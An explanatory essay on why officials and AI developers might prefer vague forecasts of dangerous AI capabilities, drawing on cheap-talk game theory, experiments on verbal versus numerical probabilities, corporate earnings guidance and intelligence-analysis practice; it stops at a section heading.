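# Why decision-makers may not want precise AI timelines and capability forecasts

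## What a precise forecast of dangerous AI capabilities would say

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. The broader term, capability forecast, covers any forecast that AI will be able to do a stated thing, with or without a date. Governments, AI companies and the foundations that fund safety research use both, because preparing for the capabilities that worry them can take years. These include helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, and doing AI research with no human help.

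Attaching a date and a probability to a dangerous AI capability makes it harder for anyone who hears the forecast to defend doing nothing. The people who commission or publish forecasts may therefore have a motive for keeping them vague, though they may also have innocent reasons. Telling these motives apart requires a clear idea of what a precise forecast would contain and what anyone could do with it.

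### From a vague sentence to a precise one

Almost nothing could prove the sentence "dangerous capabilities could arrive soon" wrong. Sharpening it takes an event, a date, a probability and an action.

A precise forecast might replace "dangerous capabilities" with a specific event, such as "an AI system that can do all of a leading AI company's research without human help". Forecasters watch for this milestone because such a system could build its successors faster than people could check them. Even people acting in good faith can define an event inconsistently. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding records), asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The main text of the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as matching the 90th-percentile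 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page requires matching the top human performance on the vast majority of such work. AI could meet these two definitions years apart. Strictly, the panellists were forecasting whether more than half of them would one day agree that AGI existed. In the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, readers traced an earlier error to a question of this type, and the institute revised both the post and its report.

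A precise forecast can replace "soon" with a date, such as "before 1 January 2028". A date misleads when it is reported without its condition. The institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it comes by then, a median year of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, which is lower than "experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests. The chance by 2039 is about 20%.

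A forecast that says something "could" happen should also give a probability, say 30%. Otherwise, readers have to guess what the forecaster meant. For example, in March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make that statement testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Its author took "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps more than 25%, and settled on about 50% as the most likely reading. The forecast would clearly have failed, the author decided, if powerful AI had not arrived by the start of July 2027. The author's own probability was about 6%.

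With an action added, the sentence becomes "There is a 30% chance that before 1 January 2028 an AI system will be able to do all of a leading AI company's research without human help, and the government should restrict the training of more capable systems if that chance is above 15%." AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once a model reaches a stated capability. These commitments include the event and the action but don't need a date or probability.

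Some existing forecasts have all four parts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate was 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was mandatory.

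### Precision, accuracy, calibration and confidence

Precision is how finely a forecaster specifies the event, the date and the probability. Accuracy is how close the forecast comes to what happens, and more precision can mean less accuracy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to work with. This trade-off mostly disappears for probabilities. Replacing "30%" with "possible" makes a forecast harder to prove wrong but no more accurate, and rounding good geopolitical forecasters' probabilities into coarse categories makes their forecasts measurably less accurate.

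Calibration is a property of many forecasts. Someone is well calibrated at 30% if the events they give a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. The Redwood author makes this point about Anthropic, noting that well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail half the time.

People often confuse precision with confidence. A forecast of "50% by the end of 2027" is precise, but the person who gives it is unsure. Someone who knows very little can still state their uncertainty precisely by giving a wide range.

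### When a probability settles the decision

The 15% in the sharpened sentence comes from the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces back to Ångström in 1922. Someone faces a possible loss L and can prevent it by paying a cost C. Paying costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. Paying is the cheaper course when C is less than p × L, so the rule is to act if

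p > C/L.

Suppose a restriction on AI training loses 15 units of value but prevents a harm of 100 units. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 15/100, or 15%. At a probability of 5%, waiting loses 5 units on average, so waiting is better. At 50%, waiting loses 50 units on average, so restricting is much better.

If the forecaster writes "could" instead, readers may take the word to mean anything from 5% to 50%. An official who waits can then claim to have read it as 5%, and one who acts can claim to have read it as 50%. Either has a respectable defence, before and after the event. If the forecaster writes "30%", an official who waits can no longer claim to have read it as 5%. They can still dispute the forecast, or argue that the restriction costs more than 15 or that the harm is less than 100, but they have to do so openly.

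How precise a forecast needs to be depends on where the decision's cut-off lies. A range of 35% to 65% is wide, but all of it is above the 15% cut-off for this restriction, so any single number within it would lead to the same decision. A range of 8% to 20% is much narrower, but it includes values on both sides of the cut-off and so doesn't settle the decision.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared the European weather centre's single yes-or-no forecast of rain with its ensemble, a set of model runs that yields a probability, over the summer of 2014. The ensemble was worth more to users at every ratio of the cost of taking precautions to the loss they would prevent. For users with very low or very high ratios, the yes-or-no forecast was worth less than knowing only how often it rains. Users have different cut-offs for acting, and only a probability lets each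 of them apply their own.

The rule needs some care when applied to AI, because few policies would prevent the whole harm. If the restriction stops only half of it, the cut-off doubles to 30%, and the official with the 30% forecast is undecided again. In general, a restriction is worthwhile if C is less than the fall in probability times L. On the specialists' figures in the biorisk study, the safeguards cut the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points. For an epidemic of 100,000 deaths, that would prevent about 1,100 expected deaths a year, which can be weighed against what the safeguards cost. The rule also assumes that someone can put a number on L and that the choice is to act now or never. Weather forecasters can check the rule over a whole season of decisions, but AI can take over AI research only once, so a leader who ignored a 30% warning and saw no harm follow would look vindicated.

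### Who publishes dated forecasts, and how they have fared

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most specific forecasts available in late 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Even this group's headline forecast for that milestone uses the word "likely" instead of a numerical probability. They did give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they named an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, as the action to take.

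Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The episode also shows that forecasters can be confident and still be wrong. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they had evidence of a speed-up that was under 4% likely in even the most aggressive version of their August model. Because they had published that probability, anyone could see how far off the forecast was.

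The median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May, put AGI at 2047, again assuming that it comes this century. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of two decades between the two forecasts.

Forecasts of faster progress have been more accurate so far, with exceptions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Results were more mixed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covers 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress.

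| Source | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI | Best 2025 score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk rating to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | It did |
| Epoch AI | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
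| Todd | FrontierMath score by end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd | AI solves a great open problem in mathematics (median of AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory biology. AI models helped the novices less than most of the forecasters had expected. There is also no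 obvious group to defer to, since superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well on 38 short-range questions from a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

This record consists mostly of forecasts about test scores and revenue, which can be checked quickly and unambiguously. It has less on the harms themselves. An official cannot use it to dismiss forecasts that give dates as hype, but could reasonably doubt any particular year.

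### Three explanations of vagueness

The most charitable explanation for a vague forecast is that the forecaster is honestly uncertain and cannot be more precise. This explanation has strong support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concluded that researchers "cannot reliably predict" when specific capabilities will emerge. It described four plausible scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Even the inputs to such forecasts are uncertain. Algorithms are estimated to become about three times more efficient each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from two to six times. The report's caution has held up in one respect. It projected in February that, on the existing trend, AI could complete software tasks lasting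 several hours by 2027, and METR measured a model at just over three hours in May 2026.

Uncertainty of this kind explains wide ranges better than it explains missing numbers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. They could find this only because the experts had given probabilities. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite a pilot study of whether AI might soon make six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Someone who would act at 15% would act on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters', and the word "plausible" hides that difference.

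Strategic vagueness is imprecision that a forecaster chooses for its effects when they could have been more precise. If it is happening, we would expect private forecasts to be more precise than public ones, and wording to get vaguer as a high-stakes decision approaches. We would also expect forecasters to avoid defining the event, even though defining it requires no foresight. But guesses about motive can be wrong. Some respondents to the Epoch AI survey expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because the scores would invite scrutiny. Based on their comments, Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, and that this helped make their forecasts too low.

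The remaining possibility is that a dated forecast does not help decision-makers choose what to do. Palmer and Richardson quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain value by changing what somebody does. A planner whose best action is the same whether a capability arrives in 2028 or 2035 does not need a more precise date, and Bengio and colleagues recommend preparing for several scenarios at once. If this explanation holds, decision-makers should be indifferent to precise forecasts, whereas strategic vagueness would make them averse. They should also ask readily for other kinds of information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists some time after 2030. By the time the study appeared, the institute's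 researchers and the biosecurity group SecureBio had already tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched them. A more precise date would not have helped a government relying on that forecast, because the government needed a test of the models already in use.

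## Why an interested forecaster chooses coarse words

An expert may know exactly how large a risk is and still be unable to convey it. An official who knows that the expert wants a slightly different policy has reason to distrust any exact figure the expert gives. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that only coarse statements are credible in this situation if the expert is limited to cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener cannot verify. A forecast that AI will reach some dangerous capability in 2028 is often cheap talk when someone makes it, as is a central banker's remark about future interest rates.

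### A small disagreement and what it costs

The model has two people, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows the size of a risk, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The receiver hears a message from the sender and then sets a restriction, also between 0 and 1.

The receiver wants the restriction to equal the risk, while the sender wants it lower by an amount b, called the bias. If the risk is 0.60 and b is 1/20, the receiver's ideal restriction is 0.60 and the sender's is 0.55. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual restriction and their ideal, and both know these preferences, including b. Wolitzky (2024) analyses this version in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes, for a sender who wants a higher value than the receiver. The solution for a sender who wants a lower value is the mirror image.

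If the receiver believed exact numbers, a sender who knew the risk was 0.60 would report 0.55 and get the restriction they wanted. A receiver who expected this would add 0.05 to every report. The sender would then report 0.50, and the receiver would have to add 0.10. These adjustments never settle at a point where the receiver learns the exact risk.

Coarse messages can survive because they rule out small lies. Suppose there are only two, "low" for risks below some cut-point c and "high" for risks above it. A receiver who hears "low" sets the restriction at the average of the low risks, c/2. After "high" they set it at (1 + c)/2. A sender whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, or senders just to one side of the cut-point would switch. That sender's ideal is c − b, so it has to lie halfway between the two restrictions:

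c − b = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 + 2b.

The cut-point is 0.7 when b = 1/10. It rises to 1 when b = 1/4, so the sender would say "low" whatever the risk, and the receiver would learn nothing.

With more than two messages, the same condition has to hold at every cut-point. It makes each category narrower than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories and their widths add up to 1, the narrowest has width 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. This has to be positive, so the number of usable messages is the largest N for which

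2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender has three. At b = 1/10, it is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the sender has two. At b = 1/4, it is already 1 for two messages, so no message is informative. For the sender with b = 1/20, the three messages work like this:

| Message | Risks it covers | Restriction that follows |
|---|---|---|
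| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Medium" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The sender and receiver disagree by only a twentieth of the scale, yet the word "low" covers more than half of it. "Low" is this broad because the sender would like the receiver to believe the risk is low anyway. Saying "high" goes against the sender's interest, so the receiver can take it to mean a fairly narrow range of risks.

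The sender stays honest because the restrictions are far apart. A sender who knows the risk is 0.60 wants a restriction of 0.55, and would understate the risk by 0.05 if they could. Saying "medium" leads to a restriction of 0.70, which is too strict for them, but saying "low" leads to 0.27, which is much too lax even for them, so they say "medium".

Finer claims would remove this protection. Suppose the receiver agreed to split "low" in half, into "very low" and "fairly low", and to respond with restrictions of 0.13 and 0.40. A sender with a risk of 0.30, which is "fairly low", wants a restriction of 0.25. That is closer to 0.13 than to 0.40, so they would say "very low", and the receiver would soon stop taking the phrase at face value. Moving the cut-points doesn't help, because four categories would need widths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and a width can't be negative.

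Three words are still very useful to a receiver who adjusts the restriction gradually, reducing their average squared error from 0.083 with no message to 0.016. But they may not help someone with a single cut-off. For example, an official who would restrict AI training at a 15% risk, and who overheard this exchange, would restrict it whichever word was used, since even "low" means a 27% risk on average.

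The bias can also be in the other direction. A campaigner who wants slightly more restriction than the government does would have cut-points at about 0.13 and 0.47. They could describe small risks fairly precisely, but would have only one word for all risks from 0.47 up.

Coarseness also hurts the sender, whose average loss in the example is about 0.018. The loss would be 0.0025 if they could commit in advance to reporting the exact risk. So even a biased forecaster would gain, before learning the risk, from a way to make precise numbers believable. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further assumptions, communication improves as the two sides' preferences get closer. But another outcome, which economists call babbling, is always possible. In it, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make any of them informative. Officials could bring this about by themselves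 if they dismissed all AI forecasts as hype.

### Why words, if numbers can be just as coarse?

In the model, the sender could say "27%" instead of "low". But if the receiver takes "27%" to mean anything from 0% to 53%, it conveys no more than "low" does. The theory therefore explains why an interested forecaster conveys coarse information, but not why they would prefer words to numbers.

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, looked for that preference in two experiments. In the first, 500 members of the American public acted as senders, who saw the share of red balls in a box and had to tell a receiver the chance of drawing one. About half of them wrote down a percentage, picked one of 13 words or phrases such as "probable", and then chose which they would rather send. The researchers sometimes rewarded them for an accurate guess by the receiver, sometimes for a high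 guess and sometimes for a low one. The remaining senders chose between a percentage and a ten-point range.

In the second experiment, 145 social scientists described the results of real policy studies to 66 government policymakers. One study, for instance, had found that a letter raised health insurance take-up by 1.2 percentage points. Some scientists earned a bonus if the policymaker's estimate was accurate. Others had a better chance of a bonus the larger the policymaker thought the effect was, and the researchers asked them to imagine they were trying to win a grant or attention.

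| Senders | Alternative to an exact number | Chose it when rewarded for accuracy | Chose it when rewarded for persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A word or phrase | 14% | 35–40% |
| Public | A ten-point range | 22% | 51–54% |
| Social scientists | A word or phrase | 13% | 41% |

The incentive to persuade raised the use of words by 25 percentage points among the public and 29 among the social scientists. The result for ranges suggests that people chose words in large part because words are imprecise. Someone who knows that the chance is 57% is lying if they say "60%", but not if they say "between 55% and 65%". A range in an AI forecast can therefore be strategic too, even though it looks more rigorous than a word.

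Because every sender wrote both messages, Thaler and colleagues could compare how much the same person slanted each one. Among the responses from people choosing between words and numbers, 48% were close to the truth in both formats and 22% were slanted in both. Another 28% combined an honest number with a slanted word, while only 2% combined a slanted number with an honest word. Requiring a number would therefore have produced a more honest message in more than a quarter of the responses.

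Senders also used words more when the truth was inconvenient. Social scientists with a reason to exaggerate were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose words over numbers for each extra percentage point in the real effect, while the size of the effect made no difference among those rewarded for accuracy. This difference is hard to explain by a general taste for plain language or a belief that policymakers dislike numbers.

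This misled the receivers. In the first experiment, they guessed about 23 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. When the sender wanted to persuade them, their guesses were off by an average of 13 points after a number and 26 after a word. The researchers told half of the receivers exactly what their sender stood to gain. These receivers may have discounted the numbers slightly, but they showed no sign of discounting the words, although correcting by about 16 points would have served them best. The policymakers, who did not know their social scientist's incentive, gave estimates 22% higher when the social scientist had a reason to exaggerate.

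In the experiment, senders were more honest than the theory assumes and receivers were more trusting. In theory, a sender who always wants the highest possible guess cannot communicate anything, because the receiver has no reason to believe them. Yet about three-quarters of the numbers from such senders overstated the truth by no more than three points. Trusting receivers make vagueness more useful to senders, because a sender gains nothing on average from slanting a message to the wary receiver in the model.

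These were anonymous, one-off exchanges in which the researchers supplied the motive. We cannot infer from them how often experts who brief governments have a similar motive, or whether it outweighs their wish to be accurate.

### Company managers sharpen and blur their forecasts

Company earnings forecasts provide evidence from people with money at stake. Managers can forecast next year's earnings per share as a single figure, a narrow range or a wide one, and share prices react more strongly to precise forecasts. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2013) compared 10,799 forecasts issued between 1999 and 2006 with insiders' trades in their own companies' shares.

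An insider who is about to sell shares wants a high price. Before insiders sold, managers gave narrower ranges for good news than at other times and wider ranges for bad news. Before insiders bought, managers did the reverse. The analysis controlled for how uncertain the managers' information was. Honest uncertainty is an unlikely explanation anyway, since it would have to rise and fall with the managers' trading plans.

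Managers widened their forecast ranges for unhelpful news more readily than they narrowed them for helpful news. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this because a narrow range is more likely to turn out wrong, while widening a range carries little risk. The effect was weaker in companies with many institutional investors, who monitor managers more closely, and stronger where investors had trouble judging how much the managers knew. AI forecasting looks like the second case, since outsiders rarely know what a developer has seen in its unreleased models.

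One could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing how precisely an organisation forecasts welcome and unwelcome developments. A developer that gives a figure for next year's revenue but says only that dangerous capabilities "could" arrive may find revenue easier to predict. Self-interest would be a more likely explanation if the developer had given a figure for the same capability when that figure was reassuring.

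Precision can also mislead. Hayward and Fitza's *Pseudo-Precision?* (2017) found that managers gave narrower earnings forecasts after things had gone badly, when one would expect them to be more cautious. The average range in the sample, from 2005 to 2011, was about 8 cents per share. Ranges were about 3 cents narrower after a company had missed its previous forecast, about 2 cents narrower after its shares had lagged behind its industry, and about 4 cents narrower after investors had reacted badly to a merger or acquisition. Hayward and Fitza argue that a precise figure acts as a smokescreen by making managers seem in control.

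Narrower forecasts appeared to raise share prices, at least for a day or so. Each cent cut from the width of the range went with a rise of about 0.06% in the share price, relative to the market, around the announcement. For an average company in the sample, replacing a typical range with a single figure would have added about $9 million to its market value.

The evidence for a smokescreen is weaker than the evidence for strategic blurring. Hayward and Fitza did not observe what the managers intended. They also found that precision helped the share price whether the forecast was good news or bad, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance when they analyzed good and bad news separately. In Cheng and colleagues' account, precise bad news should hurt the share price more. Single figures may not impress investors at all. The working paper *The Superficial Precision of Point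 Forecasts* (2023) reports that most of the sophisticated investors in its survey found ranges more informative and credible. It also shows that managers often give single figures when analysts disagree most about a company's prospects, so a single figure may reveal very little about what the managers know.

An AI developer that wants to avoid regulation might give a vague date, while one that wants to impress investors might give an exact one. The precision of a forecast is therefore poor evidence of the forecaster's honesty without knowing what they stand to gain.

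### How well the model fits AI

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias. An official listening to an AI developer may not know even the direction of the bias, because a developer can have reasons both to play down a danger and to talk up its technology. This makes the bias harder to correct for, and the receivers in the experiments corrected poorly even when they knew what the bias was.

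The model also has the sender speak only once, whereas forecasters usually have a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation encourages honesty most when people can check forecasts soon and often. They can check earnings forecasts every year, when companies report, and forecasts of AI test scores within months. A forecast that AI will take over AI research may come true too late for anyone to punish the people who denied it. A good record on test scores is some evidence of honesty about larger questions, but a forecaster could have been honest about the scores precisely because little depends on them.

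Concern for reputation can even encourage vagueness. Thaler and colleagues point out that receivers might learn over time to discount slanted messages. They also point out that a slanted number becomes an obvious error once the truth is known. If the AI Futures Project had written "unlikely" instead of a probability, its miss in 2026 would have been much harder to see.

A longer conversation can help even without a reputation at stake. In *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017), the sender and receiver exchange several rounds of messages before the receiver acts. This produces better outcomes than a single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, including 1/4, at which a single message conveys nothing. A government might therefore learn more by questioning a forecaster at length than by reading a published statement.

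Evidence that the receiver can check changes the problem much more. In models of verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces back to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose everyone knows that each AI developer has tested its model for some dangerous ability. The developer with the most reassuring result will publish it. Listeners will then assume that the silent developers got worse results, so the one with the next most reassuring result has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

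This argument applies well to tests of existing models but poorly to forecasts. A developer can let outsiders repeat a test, but it cannot prove in 2026 what its models will do in 2028. It can publish the trends and calculations behind a forecast, but outsiders cannot verify the judgement that turns them into a probability. The argument also holds only if listeners know that the evidence exists. If a developer might never have made an internal forecast, its silence is not suspicious.

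Governments can also ask more than one forecaster. Wolitzky describes how a receiver can keep two biased senders honest if both know the true risk. When their reports differ, the receiver chooses a policy that both dislike, so neither gains by lying. But AI forecasters do not all know the true risk, so their reports would often differ even if everyone were honest, and the policy would punish honest people. Listening to forecasters with opposite biases is still useful, because each is most informative when they speak against their own interest. In the example with b = 1/20, "high" from the person who wants less restriction means a risk above 0.87, and "low" from the campaigner means a risk below 0.13.

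A biased sender can also make believable comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer would ignore a claim that both are excellent. But the seller earns the same from either sale, so the buyer can trust the seller about which is better. Knowing which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain.

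By the same logic, a developer that wants less regulation overall, but doesn't mind which risk the government tackles first, could credibly say that its models will become dangerous at hacking before biology. Its claims about how soon either will happen would be less believable. Even its claim about the order may be unreliable, since Wolitzky warns that a slight preference between the two options could determine what the sender says.

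## What intelligence analysts gain and lose by giving numbers

In early 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but in their report they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

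Readers interpreted the phrase in opposite ways. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant it as a warning, in the sense that a C is a fair grade. Defence secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading it that way, but the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. The CIA quoted the phrase in papers supporting the invasion, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. After the landing failed, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

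Gray does not seem to have been vague on purpose. He told the historian Peter Wyden in 1977 that he was still troubled by his failure to insist on figures. (The 30% comes from the same interview, so he was recalling it some 16 years later.) A gap between a forecaster's precise private estimate and vague official one is therefore weaker evidence of strategic vagueness than it looks.

Intelligence agencies have argued since the 1950s about whether to express probabilities in words or numbers. Researchers have tested several of the arguments on real officials, but nobody has yet done this on the same scale for AI forecasters.

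### Vagueness as official policy

Sherman Kent of the CIA spent 14 years trying to persuade the agency to adopt a common vocabulary, with each term tied to a range of percentages. By 1964 he had failed. He blamed colleagues he called "poets", who preferred to hint at possibilities, and counted himself among the "mathematicians". A CIA officer writing under the pen name Heard (2019) judges, in a review of *War and Chance*, that the poets prevailed for the rest of the century.

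Agencies have also defended verbal estimates in writing. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser quote a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate that said numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". They also quote a 2015 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. Analysts had to choose from 34 verbal expressions instead.

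The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, took a position closer to Kent's in the same year. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts who express a likelihood to use one of seven terms, or a listed synonym:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
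| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Using this scale, the chiefs would have told Kennedy that the invasion was "unlikely" to succeed, and the CIA could hardly have quoted that in its favour. The scale would be less useful to the official with the 15% cut-off for restricting AI training, because "very unlikely" covers risks both above and below 15%.

Analysts may rarely use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used it. The analyst proposes four broader categories, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

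### How much accuracy rounding destroys

A set of forecasting tournaments made it possible to test whether anyone can forecast that finely. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency within US intelligence asked volunteers for percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to see how much accuracy they lost. If the forecasters' finer distinctions were noise, rounding would not reduce accuracy, and could even improve it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

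They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With two categories, forecasts below 50% became 25% and those above became 75%. Two categories convey about as much as the phrase "we judge that", which implies only that the analyst thinks a statement is probably true. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Strictly, these levels describe how good the basis for a judgement is, but officials often treat them as probabilities.

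The table gives the increase in the Brier score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, mostly the weakest | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained and working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, so the fine distinctions contained information. But the loss from rounding to the seven official terms was very small. If analysts used those terms as ODNI defines them, and readers understood them that way, percentages would add little to average accuracy. The large losses come from the cruder phrases that analysts often use in practice. Friedman and colleagues did not test the former analyst's proposed four categories, but the loss would probably fall between those for seven and three. Agencies might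 reasonably accept that loss if analysts who ignore the present scale would use a simpler one.

Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by huge percentages, but those percentages need careful interpretation because the scores were close to zero to begin with. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounded to 25%, it scores 0.0625, more than 150 times worse. Still, the difference between 2% and 25% matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe.

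The study probably understates how much is lost in practice by using words, because it assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its range. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people what percentage best captured "unlikely" in a financial adviser's forecast. The answers averaged 48% and varied widely.

For AI timelines, the main limitation of the tournaments is their short horizon. On average, volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The benefit of precision did not depend on the shortest forecasts, but no questions ran for many years. The tournaments show that people can make useful fine distinctions about messy political events, which sceptics had doubted, but they cannot show that the difference between a 30% and a 35% chance of automated AI research by 2030 is meaningful.

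### Numbers made some decision-makers warier

Another worry is that leaders will act on a guess as if it were a measurement, because a number looks scientific. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel, and on a larger group recruited online. Participants read about a proposed operation and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. One scenario was a special forces raid to rescue American hostages from a compound in Syria. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The other half read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead.

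Numbers did not increase support for action. Among 199 officials at Air University, who saw only the hostage scenario, average support for action was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting to gather more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online group also became more cautious. Among 208 officials at the National War College, who saw hostage, drone-strike and military-aid scenarios, numbers had almost no overall effect on support for action. Support in that group clearly fell only for the version of the hostage rescue that the Air University officials also saw.

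The researchers do not know why numbers had this effect. Part of the reason may be that officials could multiply 65% by 80% and see that the rescue had about a 52% chance of success, whereas "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much better than even odds. If so, the officials were thinking more carefully. A less reassuring possibility is that they were also biased against basing decisions on numbers.

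In the experiments, officials who saw numbers were more willing to wait, which refutes the fear that numbers generally push officials into action. This also complicates the idea that a precise forecast of dangerous AI makes inaction harder to defend. A government deciding whether to restrict AI might respond to a forecast of "30%" by commissioning another study, even if the number makes the delay harder to excuse afterwards. The effect could be different where continuing as before is the risky option, because caution in these scenarios meant calling off an operation.

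### Numbers made some estimators surer than they should be

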